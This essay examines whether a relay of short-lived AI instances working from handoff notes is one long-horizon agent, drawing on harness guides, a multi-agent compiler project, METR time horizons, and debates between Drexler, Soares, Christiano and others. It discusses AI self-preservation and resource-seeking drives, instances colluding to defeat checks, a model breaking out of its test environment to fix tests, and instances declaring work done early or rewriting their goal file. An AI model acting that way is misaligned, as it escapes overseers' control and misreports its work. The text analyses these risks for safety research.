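# Whether a relay of short-lived AI instances amounts to one long-horizon agent

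## How a relay of AI instances works, and what is in dispute

A relay of AI instances is a series of runs of an AI model that work on one project in turn, each starting from what the last one left. Developers use relays for jobs too long for a single run, such as building a web application over several days. Each run is an *instance*. Ordinary software called the *harness* starts the instances and gives them tools such as a file editor or a web browser. An instance begins with its first input and ends when the harness closes or discards its *context*, the text that the model can take into account at that moment. A *handoff* is the point where one instance ends and the next begins. The harness passes the *carried state* (notes, code, test results, task lists) across each handoff. Every instance also gets a *brief*, the standing instructions that state the project's purpose.

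No instance in a relay works on the project from beginning to end, and the last one may have only notes on the first nine tenths of the work. Developers still tend to say "the agent" did the work, but nobody has settled whether a relay is actually one agent. The question matters for AI safety because the field's best-known worries concern agents that pursue distant goals, and it is unclear whether a relay is such an agent or only a series of instances doing short tasks.

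### Why an instance ends

A language model retains nothing from one run to the next. Working on a job does not change its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Everything particular to the job sits in the context window, which has a maximum size and fills up as the model opens files and runs commands. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before.

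Models often become unreliable before their context window is full. In a later post on harness design, Anthropic reported that models tend to lose coherence on lengthy tasks as the window fills, and that some start to wrap up early as they near what they take to be its limit, which its engineers call "context anxiety". Computation is another reason to start a fresh session. The model computes each new word using everything already in the context, so a step late in a long session takes more computation than the same step in a fresh one, though providers can reduce the difference by storing and reusing part of the computation. Some instances also end because a machine crashes.

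Developers can deal with a full context window in two ways. A *context reset* clears the window and starts a new instance from a written handoff. *Compaction* replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary and continues the same session. Compaction alone did not stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, so Anthropic built its harness around resets. Opus 4.5 had largely lost this habit, and Anthropic dropped the resets and ran the agents in one session for the whole build. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets, which were no longer needed, as "dead weight".

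The number of instances in a project depends more on which model the developer uses, and what that model does badly, than on the project itself, and it can change with the next release. Anyone who bases a safety argument on short lifespans has to account for that. Compaction also makes instances harder to count, because the model then works from a summary of text it no longer has, much like a new instance after a handoff.

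The hosted service that *Scaling Managed Agents* describes takes the separation further. It splits an agent into a log of everything that has happened, a harness that calls the model, and a sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs code. Only the log has to last, because the other two parts can be replaced. If the sandbox fails, the model can request another, and if the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last recorded event. Anthropic says the service runs "long-horizon agents". The term fairly describes the work the service does for customers, but it does not show that anything in the system has a long-range goal.

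### One handoff, step by step

The 2025 guide gives the procedure in enough detail to follow a single handoff. The first session is special. Its prompt asks the model to prepare the ground: a script that starts the application, a progress log, a first entry in Git (a program that records every change to the code), and a list of the features that the finished product must have. For a copy of the claude.ai website the list ran to over 200 features, each with instructions for testing it and a field that marked it as failing. Every later session goes roughly like this:

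1. The harness starts an instance with a fresh context and gives it the brief.
2. The instance checks which directory it is in, then reads the progress log and the Git history to find out what earlier instances did.
3. It reads the feature list and picks the most important feature that still fails.
4. It starts the application and runs a basic test, so that it can repair whatever the previous instance left broken before it adds anything.
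5. It builds that one feature and tries it out through an automated browser, as a user would.
6. If the feature works, the instance marks it as passing, records the change in Git with a description, adds a summary to the progress log, and ends.

The harness then starts the next instance. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, estimates that a developer can build a working version of this relay in an evening with a short script and one data file, and that most of what the large companies add is reliability, security and monitoring.

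Anthropic's engineers settled on the routine after a simpler one failed. They had run Opus 4.5 in a loop with only a one-line request to build the site. The model tried to do everything at once, ran out of context halfway through, and left a half-built feature with no notes, so the next instance had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, according to Anthropic, an instance would see that much already worked and declare the job done. The rule of one feature per session, with the code left in working order, dealt with the half-built features, and the feature list dealt with the early finishes by showing any instance inclined to stop dozens of entries that still failed.

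That premature finish bears directly on whether a relay has a goal. Every instance in the plain loop received the same request, yet the series still stopped before the work was finished. The engineers fixed this by writing the end state into a file. The file may have given the relay a goal it had lacked, or only given each instance a better description of its own task. The published results fit both readings.

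The file is also a weak point. The engineers used strongly worded prompts to tell each instance to change only the pass mark in the list. They also chose the JSON data format because the model was less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text. AI Engineer (2026) notes that the format does not prevent destructive edits, so an instance late in the series could rewrite what the rest of the series works towards.

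The engineers' vocabulary doesn't help anyone count agents either. They refer to an "initializer agent" and a "coding agent", but according to a footnote in Anthropic's guide, the two have the same system prompt, tools and harness, and differ only in their first prompt.

### A compiler from nearly two thousand sessions

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a larger case from February 2026. Carlini set sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of most standard test suites. Strictly speaking, this was sixteen relays working in parallel on one shared store of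 code.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used no coordinating agent. A loop started a new session in a fresh environment whenever one ended. The new instance claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and if two instances claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. When an instance finished, it merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and removed its claim. The instances could communicate only through the shared files. Each usually took up what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, and an instance stuck on a bug often kept a running list of failed approaches, which later instances could read.

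Although the software had no central planner, Carlini specified parts of the design and wrote or found the tests. He gave some instances special roles, such as merging duplicate code or improving the documentation. When new features kept breaking old ones, he built a system to enforce tests on every change. Hundreds of separate failing tests had been easy to share out, but compiling Linux was one giant task, and every instance hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini, rather than the instances, found a way to divide the work. He had GCC, an established compiler, handle a random selection of most of the files, which left each instance with different files and so different bugs to fix.

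The compiler relies on GCC for one part of the start-up code on ordinary PCs, its own assembler and linker are still buggy, and the programs it compiles are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, without full success, and thought the compiler was close to the limit of what the model could do. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, judged it more favourably. Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, quotes him as saying it resembles "a competent textbook implementation". One instance accidentally ended its own loop by running a command that shut down every copy of the program the loop was running in. The accident suggests how easily a relay can be stopped, but it isn't evidence on whether relays protect themselves.

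### Lifespan, task length and objective horizon

An invented example helps distinguish the relevant lengths of time. A firm wants to move its records from an old computer system to a new one. The job takes 100 steps and is done by ten instances in turn, each of which runs for ten steps. Instance 1 surveys the records and writes a plan. Instance 4 converts the invoices in steps 31 to 40. In the last ten steps, Instance 10 compares the two systems and reports that the firm can switch the old one off.

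*Lifespan* is how long one instance runs, which here is ten steps. *Task length* is how long the whole project takes, which here is 100 steps. Researchers often prefer to measure task length by the time a skilled person would need. *Objective horizon* is how far in the future the outcomes are that a system's choices aim at, and it can't be determined by counting steps.

Suppose instance 4 can convert the invoice dates in two ways. The quick way passes every test at step 40 but discards detail that instance 9 will need at step 85, when it matches payments to invoices. The careful way takes twice as long. If instance 4 chooses the careful way so that instance 9 will have that detail, its objective horizon extends 45 steps past its end. But it might choose the careful way only because the brief requires full dates. Its horizon then need not extend past step 40, even though an observer would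 see the same behaviour.

An agent with a short lifespan can have a long objective horizon, just as people who write wills plan for what happens after they die. The reverse is also common. A web server can run for years while nothing in its operation is directed beyond the next request.

### What METR's "time horizon" measures

The best-known number in discussions of long AI tasks invites confusion here, because its name suggests an objective horizon. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes estimates of the "time horizon" of leading models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR has skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In the simplest form, the chance that the agent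 completes a task which takes a person time $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$ the exponent is zero and the chance is one half.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says explicitly that it does not mean the time an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An instance that completes a task that takes a person eight hours may have run for only an hour or two, and its choices need not have aimed at anything past the end of the test.

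METR also has a rule for distinguishing one long task from many short ones. A thousand one-hour math problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could easily be divided among different people. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. By that rule, much of the early work on the compiler was many short tasks, and building Linux was closer to one long task until Carlini found a way to split it. Moving the firm's records is one long task only to the extent that choices at step 35 limit what can be done at step 85.

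*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and finds that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not support estimates above 16 hours. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) set out METR's newer evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The same article gives the doubling time before the update as four months. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgement. For example, METR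 had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

In an outside re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. In another outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he treated the uncertainty in the human times. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

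The gap between tests and ordinary work is probably the more serious problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data of this kind to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks an AI can manage. The comparison is loose because METR's tasks are self-contained and OpenAI's come from daily work, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain all of it. The length of task a model can manage could also change a lot without any change in how far ahead it aims when making choices.

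### Goals, incentives and the dispute

Here, a system is *goal-directed* if it reaches the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, and changes its approach when the current one stops working. A script that copies the firm's records in a fixed order halts when the old system rejects its password, whereas a goal-directed system looks for a backup copy or asks for new access and still gets the records moved. Goal-directedness is a matter of degree and doesn't require consciousness or feeling. The definition also leaves open where to draw the system's boundary, so it can be applied to instance 4 alone or to all ten instances together with their files and harness.

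*Convergent instrumental goals* are subgoals that would help with almost any final goal. The idea has two standard sources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems that act in the world to achieve goals will tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and keep their goals from being altered, unless designers counteract these tendencies. Even a robot built to play chess would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argued more generally that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so one can predict them without knowing the final goal. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

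By this argument, a system set on completing the move of the firm's records has a reason to secure spare computing time, to avoid a shutdown at step 60, and to stop anyone from rewriting the brief halfway. Even if it doesn't dislike being off, a shutdown or a new brief would get in the way of reaching step 100. Bostrom added a qualification that is relevant to relays: a program that can easily copy itself has less reason to preserve any one copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

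All this depends on how far ahead the goal lies. Spare computing time at step 90 is no use to a system whose aims are complete at step 40. People therefore sometimes cite short lifespans as a reason to expect safe behaviour, which is close to Eric Drexler's argument that advanced AI can take the form of bounded services. An instance that ends after ten steps whatever it does seems to have little use for power and no future to protect. Critics answer that the relay still has a future, because the brief and the carried state keep the work directed at step 100 after each instance ends. An instance might also act for the sake of a step it will never reach, as instance 4 may have done with its dates.

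The difference matters to a developer who limits each instance to ten steps. The limit may weaken an incentive that belongs to the instances, but it won't affect one that belongs to the relay, which outlasts them all. To know what the limit achieves, the developer would have to know whether the relay has the goal of completing the move, whether any single instance does, and which of them, if either, has a reason to gather resources, avoid interruption and protect the brief from change.

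## The view that a relay is a set of bounded services

One answer to the developer is that a relay has no goal of its own that the limit could fail to cover. Instance 4 converts invoices and ends, instance 10 compares the two systems and ends, and only the firm wants the move completed. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes the fullest case for thinking about advanced AI this way. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) objects to picturing advanced AI as a single powerful mind with aims of its own. He wrote it between 2016 and 2018, before developers ran language models in relays, so applying it to relays extends his argument.

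Drexler's alternative is a pool of *services*, each of which delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. His standard example is translation. A translator might improve with deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would still have nothing more to do once it had finished the sentence. Drexler argues that enough such services, including services that develop new services, could do everything people expect of a general AI. Some would be agents with stable, limited tasks, but no agent would have to run the whole system.

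The opposing assumption is that any system of capable, rational AI agents will act as one agent, or that people must at least model it as one. Drexler calls the case for this "extraordinarily weak". Most of his reasons concern groups of agents in general, so they seem to apply to a relay.

### Systems that exist on demand

Drexler traces much of the picture of AI as a single mind to biology. An organism has to exist continuously, because its line ends if it dies before reproducing. It also has to change itself as it grows and learns, and to act in the world to survive. He considers all of these optional for an engineered system. A developer can start it when there is work, update it from outside, and make another by copying files. He thinks that even writers who avoid attributing human psychology to AI tend to assume that an advanced AI would exist continuously.

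*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) traces people's intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every intelligence known so far evolved. Two months later, Drexler substantially revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame* (2026). In the revised version, he argues that evolution and training select for different things. Evolution worked through an unbroken chain of DNA copying, so whatever survives today descends from organisms that stayed alive long enough to reproduce. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks, and the model's own persistence is not part of the score. Drexler concludes that survival drives do not arise by default, though he accepts that a model can learn survival-seeking behaviour from human writing and show it when the context prompts it.

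Relays are a very clear example of existence on demand. Instance 4 did not exist before step 31, and the project does not need it after step 40.

### What rationality demands of a system that acts once

A piece of mathematics lies behind many models of AI as a single goal-seeking agent. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between gambles, each of which gives various outcomes with known probabilities. They set four conditions on its preferences:

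- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it still does when someone mixes both with the same chance of a third gamble C.

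An agent that meets all four behaves as if it gave each outcome $x$ a number $u(x)$, its utility, and chose the gamble with the highest expected value,

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \sum_x p(x)\,u(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the chance of each outcome. It is tempting to infer that a very capable AI, being rational, must be maximising something, and that this something reaches far into the future.

Drexler replies that the conditions are easy to meet. A system visibly violates them only if its choices fit no possible utility function. This cannot happen if the system never acts, acts only once, or values all outcomes equally. No utility function fits someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, but it takes three choices to reveal that pattern. After a single choice, an observer can always assign the chosen option a utility of 1 and everything else 0. A system that translates a text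 therefore meets the conditions however much it knows, and its rationality is no evidence that it wants anything beyond the translation.

### Why several utilities do not make one

Suppose the individual services do have utility functions. Drexler's next point is that there is no canonical way to combine them into a single utility for the group. The reason lies in what the theorem provides. It fixes $u$ only up to scale and starting point, so $u$ and $3u + 7$ describe exactly the same preferences. If one service values speed and another accuracy, a group utility might take the form

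$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2$$

but nothing in either service's preferences determines the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Double the second weight and the "group" may prefer the slow method to the fast one. This does not prove that a group could never behave as if it maximised some weighted sum. It does take away the reason for assuming that it must.

Game theory gives another reason to doubt that a relay is one agent. Rational agents can interact and reach an outcome that all of them like less than another available outcome. A single agent maximising their combined utility would not choose it. Drexler also notes that users often want services to conflict, as when one system proposes a design and another criticises it for the user's benefit. If the critic is a fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input, it cannot bargain with the proposer or adapt to the proposer's purposes.

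Drexler considers another objection more fundamental. Someone who deals with several agents can choose which to speak to, and can put the same question to an agent and to its rival. Treating the set as one entity leaves out this choice, which users do have. He is right about what users can do, but this shows less about goals than he suggests. A customer can ring a company's sales and legal departments separately and compare their answers, and the company as a whole may still pursue profit. Drexler accepts that societies and organisations may be drawn towards the subgoals that worry people about AI agents.

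### From services to agencies

When language models became capable of many different tasks, Drexler began to describe an organisation instead of a pool of specialised services. *The Open Agency Model* (2023) describes generative models that produce many competing plans, critics that help compare them, and agents that carry out the selected plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget. Separate monitors report on progress so that people can revise the plan. The models receive goals as prompts, and most of the plans are discarded. Drexler thinks this suits work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which needs several skills coordinated over time. He accepts that a single agent may be efficient and harmless for driving a car or playing a board game.

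He notes that the model describes roles, and that a single very capable AI model could in principle fill any or all of them. So a relay is not excluded merely because it uses one set of weights throughout. In a footnote, though, he describes agents built on language models as opaque and unitary, and perhaps not the best starting point for safe AI. That description seems to cover each instance in a present-day relay.

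Drexler brings the argument closest to current practice in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of essays. He writes that "agentic" workflows organise behaviour around tasks and do not amount to systems pursuing goals of their own. In support, he cites a remark by the Berkeley AI Research group that the best results increasingly come from systems with several components. The remark is good evidence about how developers build systems, but a system with many components can still pursue a goal, and he gives no measurement of whether these do.

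Drexler does not claim that services are safe by nature. In 2019 he conceded that, because services can be fully general, someone could combine them to reproduce any behaviour of a unified agent. He also thought that agent-like behaviour could emerge unintentionally from interacting services. He expected perverse interactions to be routine and called for further study of the conditions that produce them, partly because he saw no clear line between agents and non-agents. One of his examples was evolution, which has produced powerful agents from much simpler systems.

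Drexler's later essays repeat the concession in another form. *The Resource Frame* denies that intelligence as such brings drives with it, but accepts that "contingent agency" can arise from how people train and deploy a system. Drexler also says the two sides carry different burdens of proof. Those who expect danger from every sufficiently capable AI need a universal claim, whereas he needs to show only that some capable systems can stay bounded and steerable. That seems a fair reply to a universal claim, but it doesn't assure a developer that a particular relay is one of those systems.

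### A relay divides work by time

Drexler's strongest cases involve systems with different, often opposed, jobs. In the relay routine that Anthropic published, however, every instance after the first has the same job. It chooses its own task, does it, judges the result and reports on it. Drexler argues against merging planning, project management, execution, reporting and auditing into one opaque process, but each instance in this relay merges most of them.

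This affects some of his arguments more than others. The one about rationality survives, but the developer cannot use it to determine whether the instance or the relay, if either, has a distant goal. An instance takes hundreds of actions, but one can treat its whole run as a single act that turns one set of files into another, and it then trivially meets the four conditions. One can treat the relay the same way, since it takes in a brief and puts out a finished product. If acting once shows that rationality does not imply a distant goal, it shows this for both the instance and the relay.

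The aggregation argument depends on whether the instances want different things. Suppose all ten instances in the firm's project rank final outcomes as the brief does, with utility $u$. Instance $i$ may use its own scale, so that $u_i = a_iu + b_i$ with $a_i$ positive. For any positive weights $w_i$,

$$\sum_i w_iu_i = \Big(\sum_i w_ia_i\Big)u + \sum_i w_ib_i$$

The right-hand side is $u$ on another scale, so the choice of weights no longer affects which outcome is best, and the difficulty of combining utilities disappears. In this case the relay has a utility function, the one that all its members share.

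Identical weights and an identical brief do not guarantee this. Each instance might aim only at getting its own part accepted. Instance 4 would then want the invoices to pass at step 40, and instance 9 would want the payments to match at step 85. The quick conversion of the dates serves instance 4 and harms instance 9. Both aims can be described as "get my part accepted", but they are aims for different outcomes, just as two chess players who both want to win want different results. Drexler's argument then applies in full. The crux is therefore whether each instance takes its goal from the whole project or only from its own part.

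The instances in the compiler project shared a purpose, but they overwrote one another's fixes when they got to compiling Linux. This supports Drexler's claim that a set of agents need not act like one efficient agent. However, the overwriting may equally have been due to disorganisation, which single agents also suffer from.

His point about addressing agents one by one still applies, in a changed form. The developer can stop at the handoff, read the files, change the brief, or start two instances from the same files and compare what they do. The developer can't set instance 4 against instance 5 in a live argument, because instance 4 ends before instance 5 starts. Drexler observes that written plans must at least be usable by whatever component comes next, and that people may be able to read them too, with caveats. Handoff notes have the same advantage. But a developer could also copy and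 question a single long session, so this access comes largely from being able to save the software's state, and the relay makes it convenient because its instances write so much down.

### Continuity and limits

No instance has to survive for the next to do its work, so the argument that continuous existence is optional applies unchanged to instances. Drexler describes continuity of knowledge without continuity of a self. His example in *The Resource Frame* is a fleet of deployed systems that pool their experience, so that each benefits from what all have encountered and no individual persists. A relay's notes on failed approaches and its test results fit this description well.

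The brief and the list of unfinished features fit this view less comfortably. They record what must become true, and the harness gives them to every new instance. Drexler lists design choices that persistently maintain a goal among the sources of contingent agency. A harness that keeps supplying the same purpose and a list of what still falls short of it looks fairly close to that. He could reply that the purpose belongs to the people who wrote the brief, who can replace it whenever they like. This is an advantage over an agent that guards its goals, provided that the developer also updates the state carried between instances, because a new brief will not do much if instance 6 still finds a task list written for the old one.

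The word "bounded" can also describe either each instance or the whole relay. Each instance can have a limit on its time and spending, and so qualify as a service, while the harness keeps starting new instances indefinitely. The compiler project ran on a loop of this kind. Moving the firm's records is a bounded task because it finishes at step 100. A relay told to keep the firm's systems running and improving would have no finishing point, even though its instances were short-lived. Drexler's claim that bounded tasks give a system no reason to seek power would then apply, at most, to the instances.

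### Would successive instances check each other?

Drexler relies on AI systems checking one another to catch a bad one, so he has to explain why they would not collude. In 2019 he listed conditions that ease or disrupt collusion, with question-answering systems in mind. Those conditions are a useful test for a relay that has one model, one brief and no separate critic.

| Condition | Eases collusion | Disrupts collusion | In a plain relay |
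|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many | Often many, but all copies of one model |
| Effect of one defector | Collusion survives | Collusion fails | Depends on whether an instance can alert a person |
| Similarity | Shared history and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Same brief, same notes |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to all | Single moves, mostly hidden | Later instances can read what earlier ones did |
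| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Patchy | The brief and the notes give it to each |

By most of the criteria in the table, a relay is not a set of bounded services. Drexler thought it natural to run fixed systems without memory on separate problems, so that no decision would depend on earlier ones, and to give each system only the information its task required. A relay deliberately does the opposite in both respects. The state passed between instances serves as memory, and the brief describes the larger project to every instance because their work would not fit together otherwise.

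One feature of a relay counts against collusion. Information passes only forwards, and an instance that has ended cannot receive a favour in return, so instances cannot make the exchanges on which ordinary collusion between repeat players depends. They would have to cooperate because they resemble each other, or because earlier instances asked them to in the notes. Drexler mentions an argument that agents with the same knowledge, objectives and way of making decisions would be effectively equivalent, which would defeat any check that relies on their independence. His answer is to build diverse systems, which a plain relay does not do. His main reasons for expecting instances not to collude are missing from a plain relay, but this is not evidence that they do collude.

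### Adding a critic or a human decision

Developers can put some of the missing structure back. The simplest critic is a fixed test that every change must pass, like those Carlini enforced in the compiler project. An instance can't change a test's result by persuasion, which is the property Drexler wanted. But tests catch only the errors someone thought to test for, so the quick conversion of the invoice dates passes every test at step 40.

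To catch that mistake, a critic would need to examine instance 4's work with step 85 in mind. The developer could start a separate instance between steps 40 and 41, give it the original and converted invoices but not instance 4's own account of them, and ask it to find lost detail that later steps will need. This critic would have a different task from instance 4 and some independence from it. It would be more independent if it ran on a different model, because another instance of the same model may overlook whatever instance 4 overlooked. The arguments about competing aims would then apply again, at least at that handoff.

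The critic has to consider the end of the project, but Drexler would presumably say that this does not reintroduce a long horizon, because judging a plan's distant effects can itself be a short task. The critic reports the drawbacks of the quick conversion and ends, and it cannot carry out a plan of its own. Whether this is enough to keep the services bounded depends on who acts on the report. If the next instance reads it and decides what to do, the relay as a whole is again making choices based on their effects at step 85, and Drexler's division between advising and choosing no longer holds.

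*Framework for a Hypercapable World* assigns the choice among plans to people, with AI systems pointing out problems and trade-offs. A handoff is a good time to make that choice, since the work has paused and most of what matters is in files. Carlini made this kind of decision when he found a new way to divide the work on Linux. But in the compiler project a session ended about every ten minutes on average, day and night, and anyone who had to approve the work at every handoff would probably stop reading it.

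Drexler's account of AI research offers a way to ration human attention. It distinguishes participation, where a person acts inside the process and may delay it, from guidance, where the person sets objectives and judges results, and from monitoring, where the person watches for reasons to step in. For the firm's records, someone might approve the plan that instance 1 writes, monitor the conversions without approving each one, and decide whether to switch off the old system instead of leaving that to instance 10. The relay would then look much more like the organisation Drexler describes, although the instances between those two decisions would still share one brief and check mostly their own work.

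## The view that a relay is one agent with a long horizon

In that arrangement, nobody outside the relay steers it between the two human decisions. Suppose a disk fault destroys half the converted invoices, and instance 6 notices, restores them from a backup and continues with the payments. An observer who knew nothing about context windows would probably describe one worker recovering from a setback. Several arguments in the AI safety literature suggest that this description would be right, or at least accurate enough to predict what the system will do next. Most of these arguments were not written about relays, so some need adapting.

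### Wanting as a pattern of behaviour

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in effect defines what a goal-directed system "wants" as whatever outcome it keeps reaching. He makes no claim about its feelings or inner workings. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people would start talking about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

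Soares then claims that wanting, in this sense, is more or less the same thing as being able to do long tasks. Long tasks involve surprises, and a system that changed its target after each one would rarely finish. He thinks an AI that succeeded at such tasks without wanting anything would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising. He allows that wanting comes in degrees, and says a chess program already wants checkmate a little, since it gets there however its opponent moves.

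The definition has no requirements about lifespan, memory or weights, so it applies to a relay as easily as to a single run. Anthropic's routine fits it fairly well. Each instance tests the application, repairs what the last one broke and picks a feature that still fails, so a series that started from a different half-built version would work toward completing the same list of features. The plain loop fits less well because it stopped early.

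Some indirect evidence links handling obstacles to doing longer tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* compares AI agents' scores on simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. An adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench at $r = 0.95$, and three other tests correlated at above 0.8. The results are preliminary, and more capable models may simply do better at everything. The tests also don't measure whether an agent keeps to a target once nobody is asking it to.

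*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a later page on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It*, repeats the claim that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The example shows an AI getting round an obstacle during a task, but it isn't evidence about what persists across a handoff.

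The compiler project is a better test of the composite, and the result is mixed. When every instance hit the same bug in Linux, the relays got stuck and Carlini found a way round it. The composite overcame the obstacle only if it includes him. By Soares's measure, the relays wanted a compiler that could build Linux, but not very strongly.

Soares adds that the target a system ends up pursuing may not be the one its developers intended. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people invented birth control to avoid having them. A relay might similarly persist in getting every entry in the feature list marked as passing, even if the website doesn't fully work.

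### Asking for X and wanting X

The best objection came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in the comments under the post. He pointed out that a system can be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X in any sense that matters for AI risk. If the user asks about Y instead, the same system may serve Y just as well. The user then controls what the system works towards, whereas arguments about AI risk depend heavily on people being unable to control what an AI wants. Christiano thought Soares had moved between two meanings of "want". He expected more capable systems to be more likely to want things, particularly reward or whatever reliably went with reward in training, but he saw no special connection between wanting things and doing long tasks.

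A reader in the discussion quoted an earlier comment in which Soares explained why answering questions would not be enough. The world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a complete plan in advance. Even a chess program can't list all its moves at the start of a game, and has to run again after each reply. Anyone who wants a difficult outcome from a question-answering system therefore has to keep running it on new observations, and has to make that running system safe. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, didn't see why this changed anything, since one could ask the model the same question at each point, and asking many times seemed to him much like asking once.

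Each handoff in a relay gives a fresh instance the brief and the latest state of the work, and the instance returns with the next part done. This is more or less the kind of system Greenblatt described. Greenblatt compared it to a short-sighted employee whom a manager with longer-term aims keeps redirecting. In that system, people write the prompts and the surrounding software, and they can read the intermediate goals in the model's written reasoning. The system could therefore reach a distant outcome even if the model, the part that nobody fully understands, had no long-term goals.

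He added that this might stop being true if agents got most of their ability from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its actions turn out. Developers have used much more of it since 2023, so his reassurance is weaker now. The employee comparison also assumes a manager, but in the firm's relay, instance 6 gets its new direction at three in the morning from a file. One commenter doubted that a company could pursue long-term aims if its members wanted nothing, since employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. If a relay is like a company, some of the wanting may be in the instances.

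Daniel Kokotajlo, who largely sided with Soares, replied that an AI that wanted whatever its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but would still want something. He preferred to ask first whether AIs that are good at long tasks also want things, and then whether people can see and change those wants. Separating the two questions seems better, because a relay could plausibly have a long-range goal and still drop it on request.

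Another reader applied Soares's view directly to composites. Studying a language model's inputs and outputs may reveal no worrying goal, but studying the inputs and outputs of the model together with a harness that repeatedly asks it for the next step may reveal one. Harder tasks reward systems that handle more obstacles on their own, so developers give the composite more room to act. After enough rounds of this, the composite could become dangerously good at reaching its target, even though nobody had trained a neural network with goals about the world. The reader was trying to state the other side's case in terms that side would accept, but thought strong forces worked against this outcome.

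Because the two boxes differ, Christiano's point about X and Y can apply differently to the model and to the relay. Suppose the firm decides at step 50 to keep its old system, and now wants only a report on the quality of its records. An instance given only this request would write the report. Instance 6 also finds a migration plan, dozens of open tasks and tests that fail until the payments have moved. If it carries on migrating, the relay has kept pursuing X even though the model would have served Y. If it writes the report, the relay is as easy to redirect as the model, and calling it a long-horizon agent means little more than that the firm had a long project.

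### The overseer

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a response to Drexler's model, the AI researcher Richard Ngo grants that services may replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single AI can do everything. But he doubts that they would remain just a collection of services. Someone has to combine them for each new task, which takes a broad understanding of the world, and he imagines developers training an overseer service to do it. The overseer would have to make complex plans and supervise them to completion, so it would probably need extremely long training *episodes*, the stretches of activity that are scored as a unit during training. If it developed goals, it could use every other service to achieve them.

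Ngo also notes that Drexler's model requires each service to perform a specific, known task. Otherwise, each lobe of a human brain could count as a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other agent. Instances in Anthropic's routine choose their own tasks, so they resemble the brain more than Drexler would want, although they choose from a list that people can read.

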